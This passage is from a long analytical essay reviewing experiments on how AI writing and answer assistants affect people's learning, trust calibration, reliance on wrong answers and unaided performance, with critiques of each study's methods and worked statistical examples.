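The people who moved from unaided writing to ChatGPT showed more connectivity than the ChatGPT group had in any earlier session. Kosmyna and colleagues mention the tool's novelty as one possible reason. They also suggest that the order of unaided and assisted work matters, an idea that Zhi and colleagues later tested directly.

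### The critics and the headlines

Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80% chance, which requires fewer participants, but a sample of 54 is still small and a sample of 18 is very small.

They also question the number of comparisons. With 32 electrodes there are 1,024 possible pairings, and Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests for each analysis. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests produce about 50 false positives on average even when the groups do not differ. The researchers say they corrected for multiple comparisons but do not describe the correction in enough detail for anyone to check it. The 121 significant differences in the alpha band are well above 50, so the groups' brain activity probably did differ in some way. That is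 much weaker than evidence that any particular connection differed, and the paper bases much of its interpretation on particular connections.

The study's reporting also has problems. One chart includes people who switched from no tools to a search engine, although nobody in the study did so. The discussion describes the unaided group as more satisfied with their essays, but the search group was the only one whose members were all satisfied every time. The search group's results also undermine the claim that more outside help means more cognitive debt, because its members could quote their essays about as well as people with no tools. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study's weaknesses are epistemological as well as technical.

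The software engineer Sean Goedecke raises another objection in *Is this your brain on ChatGPT?* He suspects that many participants were happy to paste in an answer to a dull question and collect their $100. If so, their low brain activity would reflect low motivation, and an assistant makes it easier for unmotivated people to put in little effort.

Kosmyna and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call for larger and more varied samples, say that their findings may not apply to other tasks, and describe the evidence for cognitive debt as preliminary. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) wrote that peer review had begun and that they had released the paper early to gather feedback. The FAQ predates the commentary by Stanković and colleagues, so it does not address their statistical points.

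By then, coverage of the study had escalated into headlines saying that ChatGPT makes people dumber, as Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* describes. The study's FAQ asks journalists to avoid words including "brain rot", "damage" and "dumb". The request is fair, but the paper encouraged some of the alarm by warning of "a likely decrease in learning skills".

The study supports the conclusion that people who wrote with ChatGPT composed less of the text themselves and remembered less of it when they had no reason to memorise it. It did not show lasting decline, because the researchers never tested participants' writing ability before and after a period of ChatGPT use. It also did not show brain damage, because EEG connectivity does not measure injury.

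### A summary or a page of links

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) provides stronger evidence on a narrower question. Its seven experiments, with 10,462 participants, compared people who learned about a topic from a language model's summary with people who used web search. Participants then wrote advice on the topic, in some experiments for an imagined friend.

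People who used the language model spent less time with the results and wrote sparser advice than people who used web search. *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (infoDOCKET, 2025) reports that in one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. They found the advice based on language models less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

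To test whether the chatbot had supplied worse information, Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same core facts, and the difference remained. Melumad (2025) explains in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that it also remained when both groups used Google, one with its AI summary and the other with standard links. Adding live web links to the chatbot's answers did not remove the difference, because people who had a summary tended not to explore the sources. Melumad and Yun theorize that people learn partly by finding and combining sources, which a summary does for them.

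Some of this evidence on depth comes from participants' own reports of how much they learned, which have the usual weaknesses of self-ratings. The blind ratings are more convincing because they measure what people could do with their knowledge. But PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People who are affected by the results might follow more links.

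A smaller experiment had a similar result. Refractor, a science news site, reports that 91 students researched nanoparticles in sunscreen with either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote an explanation without notes. The ChatGPT users found the task very easy but gave "surprisingly bad answers", according to Stadler, one of the researchers.

In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) tracked the everyday web browsing of people who started using language models at different times. Adoption was associated with a sustained increase in the number of different websites people visited. This is compatible with Melumad and Yun's findings, since people may open fewer pages per question but ask more questions. They may also use what *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* calls hybrid search, in which they clarify the problem with AI and then check the answer with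 a search engine. Or they may have adopted the tools because they had just taken on a project that needed more research.

Evidence on study time suggests the opposite. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily solve, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. The worse test results make it unlikely that students spent less time because they were learning faster.

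### When the assistant handles only the wording

In a hypothetical case, an analyst has an hour to write a memo on whether her town should close its high street to cars. She spends 45 minutes on the argument, comparing traffic counts, phoning a shopkeeper who objects, and dropping a claim about air quality because the data are too old. An AI assistant then turns her notes into prose. She spends the rest of the hour checking that the prose keeps her meaning, but she can't quote a sentence from it when asked.

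A colleague gets the whole argument for a memo from the assistant and spends an hour rewriting it. He can quote several sentences and feels the memo is his, but he would struggle to say what would happen to deliveries.

The colleague appears to have thought more deeply when judged by quotation, ownership and time spent writing. A better test would be to ask both of them to answer an objection that the memo does not mention, or to say which conclusions would change if the traffic counts were wrong. The analyst should do well on both.

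Participants in the Boston study's ChatGPT group used it in different ways. One said it "helped with grammar checking, but everything else came from the brain", another asked it for a structure and then added ideas, and others pasted in whole essays. Kosmyna and colleagues averaged these participants together, so the group results can't show whether using ChatGPT only for wording reduces depth of reasoning.

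Having an assistant write the draft might make a user's reasoning shallower to some extent. Writers often discover a gap in an argument when they try to write the sentence connecting its two halves. An assistant can write a smooth sentence that hides the gap, and an analyst will notice only if she reads the draft as critically as she read the traffic counts behind it.

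## Skepticism, reliance and trust calibration

Suppose the assistant's draft of the high-street memo says that deliveries to shops fell by 30% when a nearby town closed its high street to cars, a claim that was not in the analyst's notes. If she wonders whether the figure is right, that is skepticism, and if she phones the other town's council to check it, that is verification. Her trust in the assistant is her belief about how often it gets such figures right. If she leaves the figure in the memo, she has relied on the assistant, whether or not she trusts it.

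Any of these can occur without the others. She may doubt the figure but keep it because she has only ten minutes left. She may trust the assistant but still phone the council because a hostile committee will read the memo. Or she may delete the sentence only because it is off topic, and a researcher looking at her edits would probably mistake this for skepticism.

Engineers and psychologists who studied automation distinguished trust from reliance long before chatbots. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarises Lee and See's 2004 account, in which trust is an attitude that links people's beliefs about an automated system to their intention to rely on it. Researchers can observe reliance directly because it is behaviour, but they have to ask people about trust or infer it.

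### Following an assistant without trusting it

Reliance depends on the alternatives as well as on trust. Suppose the analyst thinks the assistant gets such figures right 60% of the time, and that her own guess would be right 30% of the time. If she must give a figure and can't check it, the assistant's is the better choice, even though she expects it to be wrong 40% of the time. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly say that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly, and may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

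Yazan and colleagues found some evidence of this split. Their 407 participants in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city threatened by floods, where experts wanted to set aside money for the risks of a new barrier system. Participants approved or rejected the budget, then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% (depending on the assistant's style) switched to rejecting it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

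People who rated their own AI literacy higher had less trust in the assistant's competence, yet they were more likely to end up agreeing with it. Yazan and colleagues suggest that they may have used its advice strategically, or overrated their ability to judge it. Both associations were weak, and participants rated their trust only after deciding. The scenario also had no right answer, so agreeing with the assistant doesn't show that these people relied on it too much. They may have found its arguments good despite trusting it less.

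### Doubting an answer and checking it

If skepticism and reliance can vary independently, researchers need to measure both, but they seldom do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. Most of the interventions aim to make people doubt or check an answer, but the researchers usually record only people's final decisions and infer whether they doubted or checked the answer.

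That inference can be wrong in two ways. A warning might reduce reliance on wrong answers only because people now doubt every answer, including the right ones. Or it might make people doubt an answer they can't check, without changing their decisions. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues cite, interventions that drew attention to sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. If the study had measured only reliance, the interventions would have seemed to have no effect on skepticism.

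Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for doubt. Something in the answer may look wrong, such as an impossible date, or the user may know that assistants often make mistakes in certain kinds of content, such as citations. Often nothing in the answer raises doubt. None of the studies compared different kinds of content, so it is unknown whether people check the error-prone kinds more carefully.

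Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what people did between getting an answer and accepting it. Their 77 participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers secretly instructed the GPT-4-based assistant to include plausible errors, such as a high ranking for matches on the moon.

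A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, pasting and pauses. The researchers split the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to group windows with similar behaviour, and examined how much the planted errors had affected the final answers of the people in each group. People who relied less on the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit text after pasting it. People who relied on them more pasted long passages unchanged or went back to the assistant before ranking each item.

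Surprisingly, nine people in the survival task relied heavily on the assistant's errors even after pausing for a long time, then typing and deleting text in a message to it. Some of their messages were good objections, like "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant who relied heavily on the assistant reported, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me."

These participants seem to have been skeptical of the assistant's answer, but they tried to verify it by asking the assistant again. The researchers had told the assistant to defend its errors with convincing reasons, so this was unlikely to help. Participants also had a search engine open next to the chat, which could have settled some of the questions.

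The study's design encouraged reliance. Participants had to use the assistant, the time limit made the tasks hard to finish without it, and they knew that careless work might reduce their pay. Liu and colleagues also inferred doubt from pauses and from what participants wrote afterwards, but people can also pause because their attention has wandered. The researchers say they have too little data to predict overreliance from a person's behaviour.

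### Two measures of appropriate reliance

A person relies on an assistant appropriately if they follow its right answers and reject its wrong ones. To measure this, researchers usually ask people to answer a question alone, show them the assistant's answer and let them change their own. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. When the person and the assistant agree from the start, researchers learn little about reliance, because the person would probably have given the same final answer without any advice.

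Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two measures based on the cases where one of them is right and the other wrong. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, is the share of initially wrong answers that people correct after right advice. Relative self-reliance, or RSR, is the share of initially right answers that people keep despite wrong advice:

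RAIR = wrong answers corrected after right advice ÷ all initially wrong answers that met right advice

RSR = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers that met wrong advice

Ideally, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) would both be 1. Someone who always follows the assistant has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignores it has the reverse.

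Suppose three people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each person's first answer and the assistant's answer are both right on 30 questions and both wrong on 10. Only the assistant is right on 40, and only the person is right on the other 20.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 28 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| RAIR | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
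| Right answers kept against wrong advice | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| RSR | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Final answers that match the assistant's | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Final answers that are right | 62 | 70 | 78 |

Each of the three users agrees with the assistant on 84 final answers, so they have the same agreement fraction, as defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). They also have the same switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements where the person changes to the assistant's answer. Each user switches in 44 out of 60. Neither measure shows that User C is much better than User A at telling good advice from bad and gets 16 more questions right.

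Despite a high RAIR of 0.8, User B gets 70 answers right, the same number as if they had accepted all of the assistant's answers unread. User B keeps 8 right answers by resisting bad advice but loses 8 others by resisting good advice.

The main weakness of both measures is that users must first give an initial answer. Outside the laboratory, people often ask the assistant before they have formed a view, and having to commit to an answer first may make them think harder than they normally would.

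### Cognitive surrender

In Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, participants could turn to the assistant before doing any thinking of their own. The paper introduces the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. Shaw and Nave contrast this with cognitive offloading, which they regard as a strategic choice that leaves the person's own reasoning active. (Other researchers use offloading more broadly, to include both.)

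They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. A question in this style would be "A cup and saucer cost £11 together, and the cup costs £10 more than the saucer. How much is the saucer?" Many people think of £1, but the answer is 50p.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. About a third had no assistant. The others could choose whether to open a chat with GPT-4o on each question. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

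| First experiment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and giving right answers | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and giving wrong answers | 31.5% |

People with the assistant opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong, people who had it were more confident in their answers overall than people who didn't (77% compared with 65%).

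The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. On a question without the assistant, accuracy was 33% with the time limit and 47% with no limit. Hurried people who used the assistant at least twice got 71% right when its answers were right and 12% when its answers were wrong. This fits the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, in which early access seemed to help people who were short of time, though that assistant did not give false information.

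In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more distrustful of the assistant overall. But they still followed most of the wrong answers.

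Shaw and Nave always combined the payments with the feedback, so their experiment can't show which of them caused the improvement. Part of the improvement was also unrelated to the assistant. On a question without the assistant, the group with payments and feedback got 64% right and the control group 42%, which suggests the first group was trying harder or thinking more carefully in general.

### Surrender or a sensible bet

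Someone who follows a source because it is usually right will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. If participants were only doing this, "surrender" is a misleading name. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

Their own figures make it possible to work out when having the assistant pays off. Let p be the share of questions on which it gives the right answer. If people use it in the same way as in the first experiment, then:

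accuracy with the assistant = p × 71.0% + (1 − p) × 31.5%

This average equals the unaided 45.8% when p is about 0.36, so an assistant that was right only 40% of the time would still have slightly raised participants' scores. They would average 51% with an assistant that was right 50% of the time, roughly its accuracy in the experiment, and 67% with one that was right 90% of the time. Participants who had used ChatGPT before had good reason to expect it to solve short puzzles like these, and they received no information to the contrary in the first experiment.

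The proportion of wrong answers that people followed also overstates the harm. The assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, and people without the assistant got 54% of the questions wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions, including those where people didn't open the chat. If the assistant affected only the 52.8% of questions where they did, it lowered accuracy on those by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. People followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they saw, but on this assumption only about 27, on balance, replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

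Using the assistant looks less like a sensible bet in the third experiment. The people who received payments and feedback were better at the puzzles on their own, so the assistant had to be right about 53% of the time to be worth having, and it was right less often than that. Those who used it at least twice averaged about 63%, roughly the same as the group's 64% on a question without it. But each person had the assistant for only six questions, so they had little chance to learn how unreliable it was.

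Individual differences don't show which explanation is right either. People who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, as both explanations would predict. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. They may have scrutinised the answers more, but they also had less reason to rely on the assistant, because their own answers were better.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) examines whether people still admit ignorance when an AI that is wrong most of the time offers them an answer. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people without AI said they didn't know 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With AI advice, they said they didn't know 3% of the time and were right 9% of the time. Paying people for accuracy raised these figures only to 8% and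 16%.

The Next Web reports that the researchers chose a model that was usually wrong on these questions so that nobody could explain the result as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That argument works only if participants could tell that the tool was unreliable. If they assumed it was about as good as the assistants they normally use, following it was reasonable. The fall in "I don't know" answers is harder to defend, because someone who accepts an answer without being able to judge it has good reason to say they don't know.

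These experiments show that people rely heavily on assistants and often fail to notice their errors. They don't show that people have stopped judging for themselves, because Shaw and Nave identified surrender by its outcome. They would count it as surrender if a participant worked through a puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the assistant agreed. A better test would be to tell some participants that the assistant is right only half the time. People who follow the assistant because they expect it to be right should then follow it much less, while people who have stopped judging its answers should follow it as much as before.

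### Confidence and accuracy

People can judge well when to rely on an AI assistant only if they know how often they and the assistant are likely to be right. A person's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the answers they hold with 80% confidence are correct. Likewise, their trust in the assistant is well calibrated if they expect it to be right about as often as it is.

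Shaw and Nave measured people's confidence in their own answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants gave one rating for the whole test in the first experiment and rated each answer in the third.

| | Average confidence | Answers that were right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no assistant | 65% | 46% | 19 points |
| First experiment, assistant available | 77% | 51% | 26 points |
| Third experiment, no assistant | 78% | 53% | 25 points |
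| Third experiment, assistant giving right answers | about 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| Third experiment, assistant giving wrong answers | about 82% | 38% | 44 points |

Participants were overconfident even without the assistant. In the first experiment, the assistant made them more overconfident by raising their confidence more than their accuracy. In the third, confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 26 points on questions with the assistant, almost the same as without it. The evidence that assistants make people more overconfident on average is therefore mixed, at least when the assistant is wrong half the time.

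The last two rows point to a clearer problem. People were about equally confident whether the assistant had given them a right answer or a wrong one, so their confidence would have been little help in deciding which answers to check. Confidence was still weakly related to accuracy. Each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. For a well-calibrated person, the chance would rise to 60%.

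These figures describe confidence in one's own answers, which can differ from trust in the assistant. Shaw and Nave also measured trust, but they used a short questionnaire whose scores can't be compared directly with accuracy, so they could tell who trusted AI more but not who trusted it too much. To measure trust calibration, researchers have to ask people how often they expect the assistant to be right and compare that with how often it is.

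An answer's wording also affects users' confidence in it. Blanchard and colleagues cite work in which matching explanations to the model's actual certainty narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. In another experiment they describe, people who looked for product information with a language model enjoyed the experience more than people who used ordinary search, even when the model led them to less accurate decisions. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier findings that even people with higher AI literacy can misjudge their own performance when they work with AI.

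### How trust changes with experience

People could in principle calibrate their trust by watching the assistant succeed and fail. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 trials, ten each in grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On every trial, participants saw the assistant's answer, chose whether to use it and found out whether it was right. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to be right in future.

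On 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the number they gave did not change at all. To judge how much it should have changed, the researchers compared it with a Bayesian benchmark, which combines a person's starting belief with what they have seen since:

expected accuracy = (S × starting belief + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

S measures how firmly the person holds the starting belief, as a number of imaginary earlier trials. Suppose someone starts at 70% with S = 10. After one failure, the benchmark falls to 7 ÷ 11, or 64%. After one success, it rises to 8 ÷ 11, or 73%.

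On average, people's reports moved about half as far as the benchmark. Those that moved at all went about 95% as far as the benchmark, but they were outnumbered by reports that didn't move, which lowered the average. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding from the 95% figure that people update almost perfectly once they start, because it excludes every trial on which the report didn't move.

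They also warn that people may report the same number even when their belief has changed. As the example shows, the correct change after one trial is often only a few points, and it gets smaller as trials accumulate. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten would seem to have learned nothing from most trials, even if they were updating their belief correctly.

The benchmark also helps to interpret surrender. If a participant in Shaw and Nave's third experiment starts out 90% sure of the assistant, again with S = 10, and then sees it fail twice and succeed once, the benchmark falls to (9 + 1) ÷ 13, or 77%. Even a perfect Bayesian with those starting beliefs would expect the assistant to be right most of the time, and might reasonably keep following it. The experiment was too short to show whether people keep following an assistant after plenty of evidence against it.

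Biswas and colleagues found that AI literacy, enjoyment of thinking, general trust in automation, self-confidence and task success did not predict who kept the same rating of the assistant throughout a task. The circumstances of each trial mattered more. People were more likely to change their rating when the result surprised them, and less likely when their rating was already high. They also changed it a little more often in the first three trials of a task than later.

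Some people never changed their estimate of the assistant's accuracy in all 30 trials. The results they saw were as surprising as everyone else's, and their starting estimates were about as far off, by roughly 30 points. By the end of a task, the others had reduced their error to 21 points on average, while those who never changed their estimate were still off by 30.

Participants in this experiment found out after every trial whether the assistant had been right. Most users get this feedback only if they check the answers themselves. If the analyst stops phoning councils because the last five figures were correct, she will have no way of noticing when the assistant's figures become less accurate. Her trust may still be justified, but only by answers she checked some time ago. Researchers have also studied this loop between trust and checking in simulated populations.

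## Unaided performance and persistence after brief use

People who accept an assistant's answers may do worse only later, when they have to work without it. To check for this, researchers randomly assign people to solve a set of practice problems with or without an assistant, then test everyone without one.

The important comparison is between the two groups' scores on the final test. People who had the assistant nearly always do worse once it is removed, but that drop alone is not evidence of harm, because the assistant supplied some of their practice answers.

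Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,222 participants. (They are a different team from Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who planted errors about survival on the moon.)

### Two experiments on fractions and one on reading

In Experiment 1, participants worked through 12 fraction problems that grew harder, from 3/5 + 1/4 to sums with several brackets. One group had a chat assistant that could see each problem and would give the full answer on request. Everyone then got three more problems without the assistant. Participants could skip any problem by pressing a button, and the researchers used the share of skipped problems to measure persistence.

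| | Solved, after assistant | Solved, control | Skipped, after assistant | Skipped, control | Cohen's d for solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | 0.45 |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | no reliable difference | no reliable difference | 0.20 |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

Experiment 1 probably exaggerates its result because of how it screened participants. It had no test before the assistant appeared, so people who couldn't do fractions had to be screened out using problems that one group solved with help. Someone who couldn't add fractions would fail that screen in the control group but pass it with the assistant. The assisted group would then keep weak participants that the control group lost, and would score lower on the unaided test even if the assistant had affected nobody.

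Liu and colleagues corrected this in Experiment 2, where 667 new participants solved three easy problems alone before learning which group they were in. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions during practice and removed it before the test, just as they removed the assistant from the other group. Everyone had already seen these solutions, so the sidebar taught the control group nothing extra. The gap between the groups in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and d fell from 0.45 to 0.20. I doubt that better screening explains the whole drop, since chance also affects such estimates, but the d of 0.20 is the better estimate to use for fractions. Its margin of error is at least 0.15 either way.

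The smaller effect remained when Liu and colleagues analyzed only the people who had solved all three easy problems, roughly 140 in each group. Those who had used the assistant solved 78% of the test problems, compared with 85% for the control group.

Experiment 3 tested reading. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, for instance about whether bus lanes slow commuters down, and chose how the second author would respond to the first. They did five of these tasks with or without GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, then three more alone. After exclusions, 168 people remained. The margin of error for the effect size, d, runs from 0.11 to 0.73. That range includes the 0.20 from Experiment 2, so the results don't show that reading suffers more than arithmetic.

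### What skipping measures

Skips are hard to interpret as a measure of persistence. People skip problems they can't solve as well as problems they don't want to work on, and a person who gives up may guess instead of skipping. In the reading experiment, Liu and colleagues counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, which caught some of the guessing. Timing how long people work on problems they fail to solve would measure persistence more directly.

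Skipped problems count as unsolved, so part of the gap in solve rates in each experiment comes from the assisted group skipping more often. The rest comes from more wrong answers. In Experiment 1, the share of problems skipped was 9 percentage points higher in the assisted group than in the control group, and the share answered wrong was 8 points higher, which together make up the 17-point gap. Of the problems they attempted, the assisted group solved 71% and the control group 83%. In the reading experiment, the same calculation gives 83% for the assisted group and 90% for the control group.

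The evidence on giving up is weaker than the evidence on unaided performance. The difference in giving up was not reliable in the largest experiment, and in the reading test it rests on few skipped questions, about 20 of 255 in the assisted group and two or three of 249 in the control group. When Liu and colleagues removed the two lowest scorers from the assisted reading group, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, which was still reliably above the control group's.

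### Asking for answers, hints or nothing

In Experiment 2, 61% of the people with the assistant mainly used it to get answers. They went on to solve 65% of the test problems. People who mainly asked for hints solved 76%, and people who never used the assistant solved 89%.

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the low score of those who asked for answers may not be due entirely to copying. The non-users practised without AI help, as the control group did, yet they beat the control group by 12 points. Ignoring an available chatbot is unlikely to have improved their fractions. More likely, people who are good at fractions see no need to ask for help. If so, the people who asked for answers were weaker to begin with, which explains part of their low score.

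Liu and colleagues report that participants who took answers from the AI also scored below their own pretest results. This doesn't settle whether taking answers caused the decline, because the pretest was easier. It included 2/3 × 1/2, while the final test included (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4). The scores of people with a weak grasp of fractions would fall more on the harder problems, whatever they had done between the tests.

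This weakness is common in the field. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviewed experiments that randomised either access to an assistant or how it helped, and found none that randomised how much of the thinking people did themselves.

An experiment published since then comes closer. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave guidance by default and a full answer only on explicit request. Between problems, randomly chosen participants got feedback on how much help they had been requesting and what that implied for their skill. The feedback roughly halved the odds of taking a full answer. It also raised the odds of a right answer in the later unaided test by 51%, enough to raise a 50% chance to 60%. Differences in ability can't easily explain this improvement.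 But the feedback also urged people to reflect on whether they understood the method, which may have helped them even on problems where they would not have asked for the answer.

### Why the assisted group did worse

The control group had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems unaided, which was directly useful practice for the test. One of the test's three problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was an exact repeat of a practice problem in both fraction experiments, and another contained the same sum, 2/3 + 1/4. Control participants had already met that sum twice, with no assistant to work it out for them. On this account, the assistant did no damage and only left its users without a warm-up for the test.

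Practice effects can be large over such short periods. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people puzzles in which they put six objects in order from five clues. People who never used AI help improved from 2.0 to 3.9 correctly placed objects per minute in under an hour. Participants with cheap access to help improved by 1.3 objects per minute, compared with 2.0 for those with no access. That difference is statistically weak, and because both groups improved, the smaller gain is not a loss of ability.

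Missed practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading results. The test texts were new, and five practice questions are unlikely to improve comprehension much, though participants may learn the format from them.

Another possibility is a contrast effect, in which a problem feels worse because the AI would have solved it a minute earlier. Removing the comparison group's sidebar of tips in Experiments 2 and 3 was meant to equalise this effect, and a gap remained. But losing a list of tips is much less disruptive than losing a tool that solves the problems. A ten-minute break or a few unscored problems before the test would be a better control.

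Effort may also have differed between the groups. The instructions told everyone, "Your payment does NOT depend on how many problems you answer correctly." Skipping to the end was therefore a reasonable way to earn the same money sooner, and the assisted group had just seen how little work the task could take. In Experiment 2, the instructions also urged the control group to use pen and paper and take its time, and the reading instructions likewise told the control group to take its time. The assisted group was encouraged to use the AI instead. Some control participants may have done better because they had paper in front of them.

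Real impairment, meaning that people ended up less able than they started, has the least support. A few minutes with a chatbot can hardly erase arithmetic that adults learned at school, and the only evidence that the same people got worse comes from comparing their later scores with the easier pretest. I think missed practice and reduced effort explain most of the fraction result, and that reduced effort is the more likely cause of the reading result.

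Liu and colleagues propose two mechanisms for the loss of persistence, both of which concern effort more than skill. First, an assistant that finishes a task in seconds may change people's sense of how long the task should take, so that unaided work feels slow and laborious. They compare this to getting used to a higher income, and expect the effect to grow, because each problem handed to the assistant makes the next one feel more tedious to do alone. Second, people learn what they can do by struggling with things and sometimes succeeding, so someone who never struggles may give up on problems they could have solved. Researchers could test both ideas by asking people before and after practice how long a problem should take and how many they expect to solve.

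Liu and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. Participants used the assistant briefly and were tested immediately afterward, and the assistant gave complete answers on demand. The researchers don't know whether the effect would last an hour, or whether it would grow or fade with daily use. Their warning that it could become "profound and difficult to reverse" over months or years is a conjecture they have not tested.

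### Learning a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied a skill that was new to its participants, unlike fractions, which most adults learned long ago. The 52 participants were programmers who used the language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, describes them as mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding.

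After a warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run, and the other was to fetch records and handle missing ones. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on debugging, reading code and Trio's concepts without AI.

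The assisted group averaged about 50% on the 27-point quiz and the unassisted group about 65%, a difference of 4.15 points (d = 0.74, with a margin of error of nearly 0.6 either way). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. People without the assistant ran into more errors while coding and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

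The assistant saved about two minutes on average, too little to distinguish from chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to it. The average slightly understates its usefulness because everyone with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted participants into six patterns:

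| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
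| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored the same as the average person without an assistant, and finished slightly faster. Handing over the debugging was the lowest-scoring pattern and also the slowest, so it didn't save time. These groups are very small and, like the answer-takers and hint-seekers in the fraction experiment, self-selected. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish that the patterns caused the scores. People's understanding of Trio may have determined how they used the assistant, since a programmer who is lost can't ask a good conceptual question and can only paste in the error.

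None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so this result is about failing to acquire a skill. They received a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as possible, which favours handing the work over to AI, although they knew a quiz was coming.

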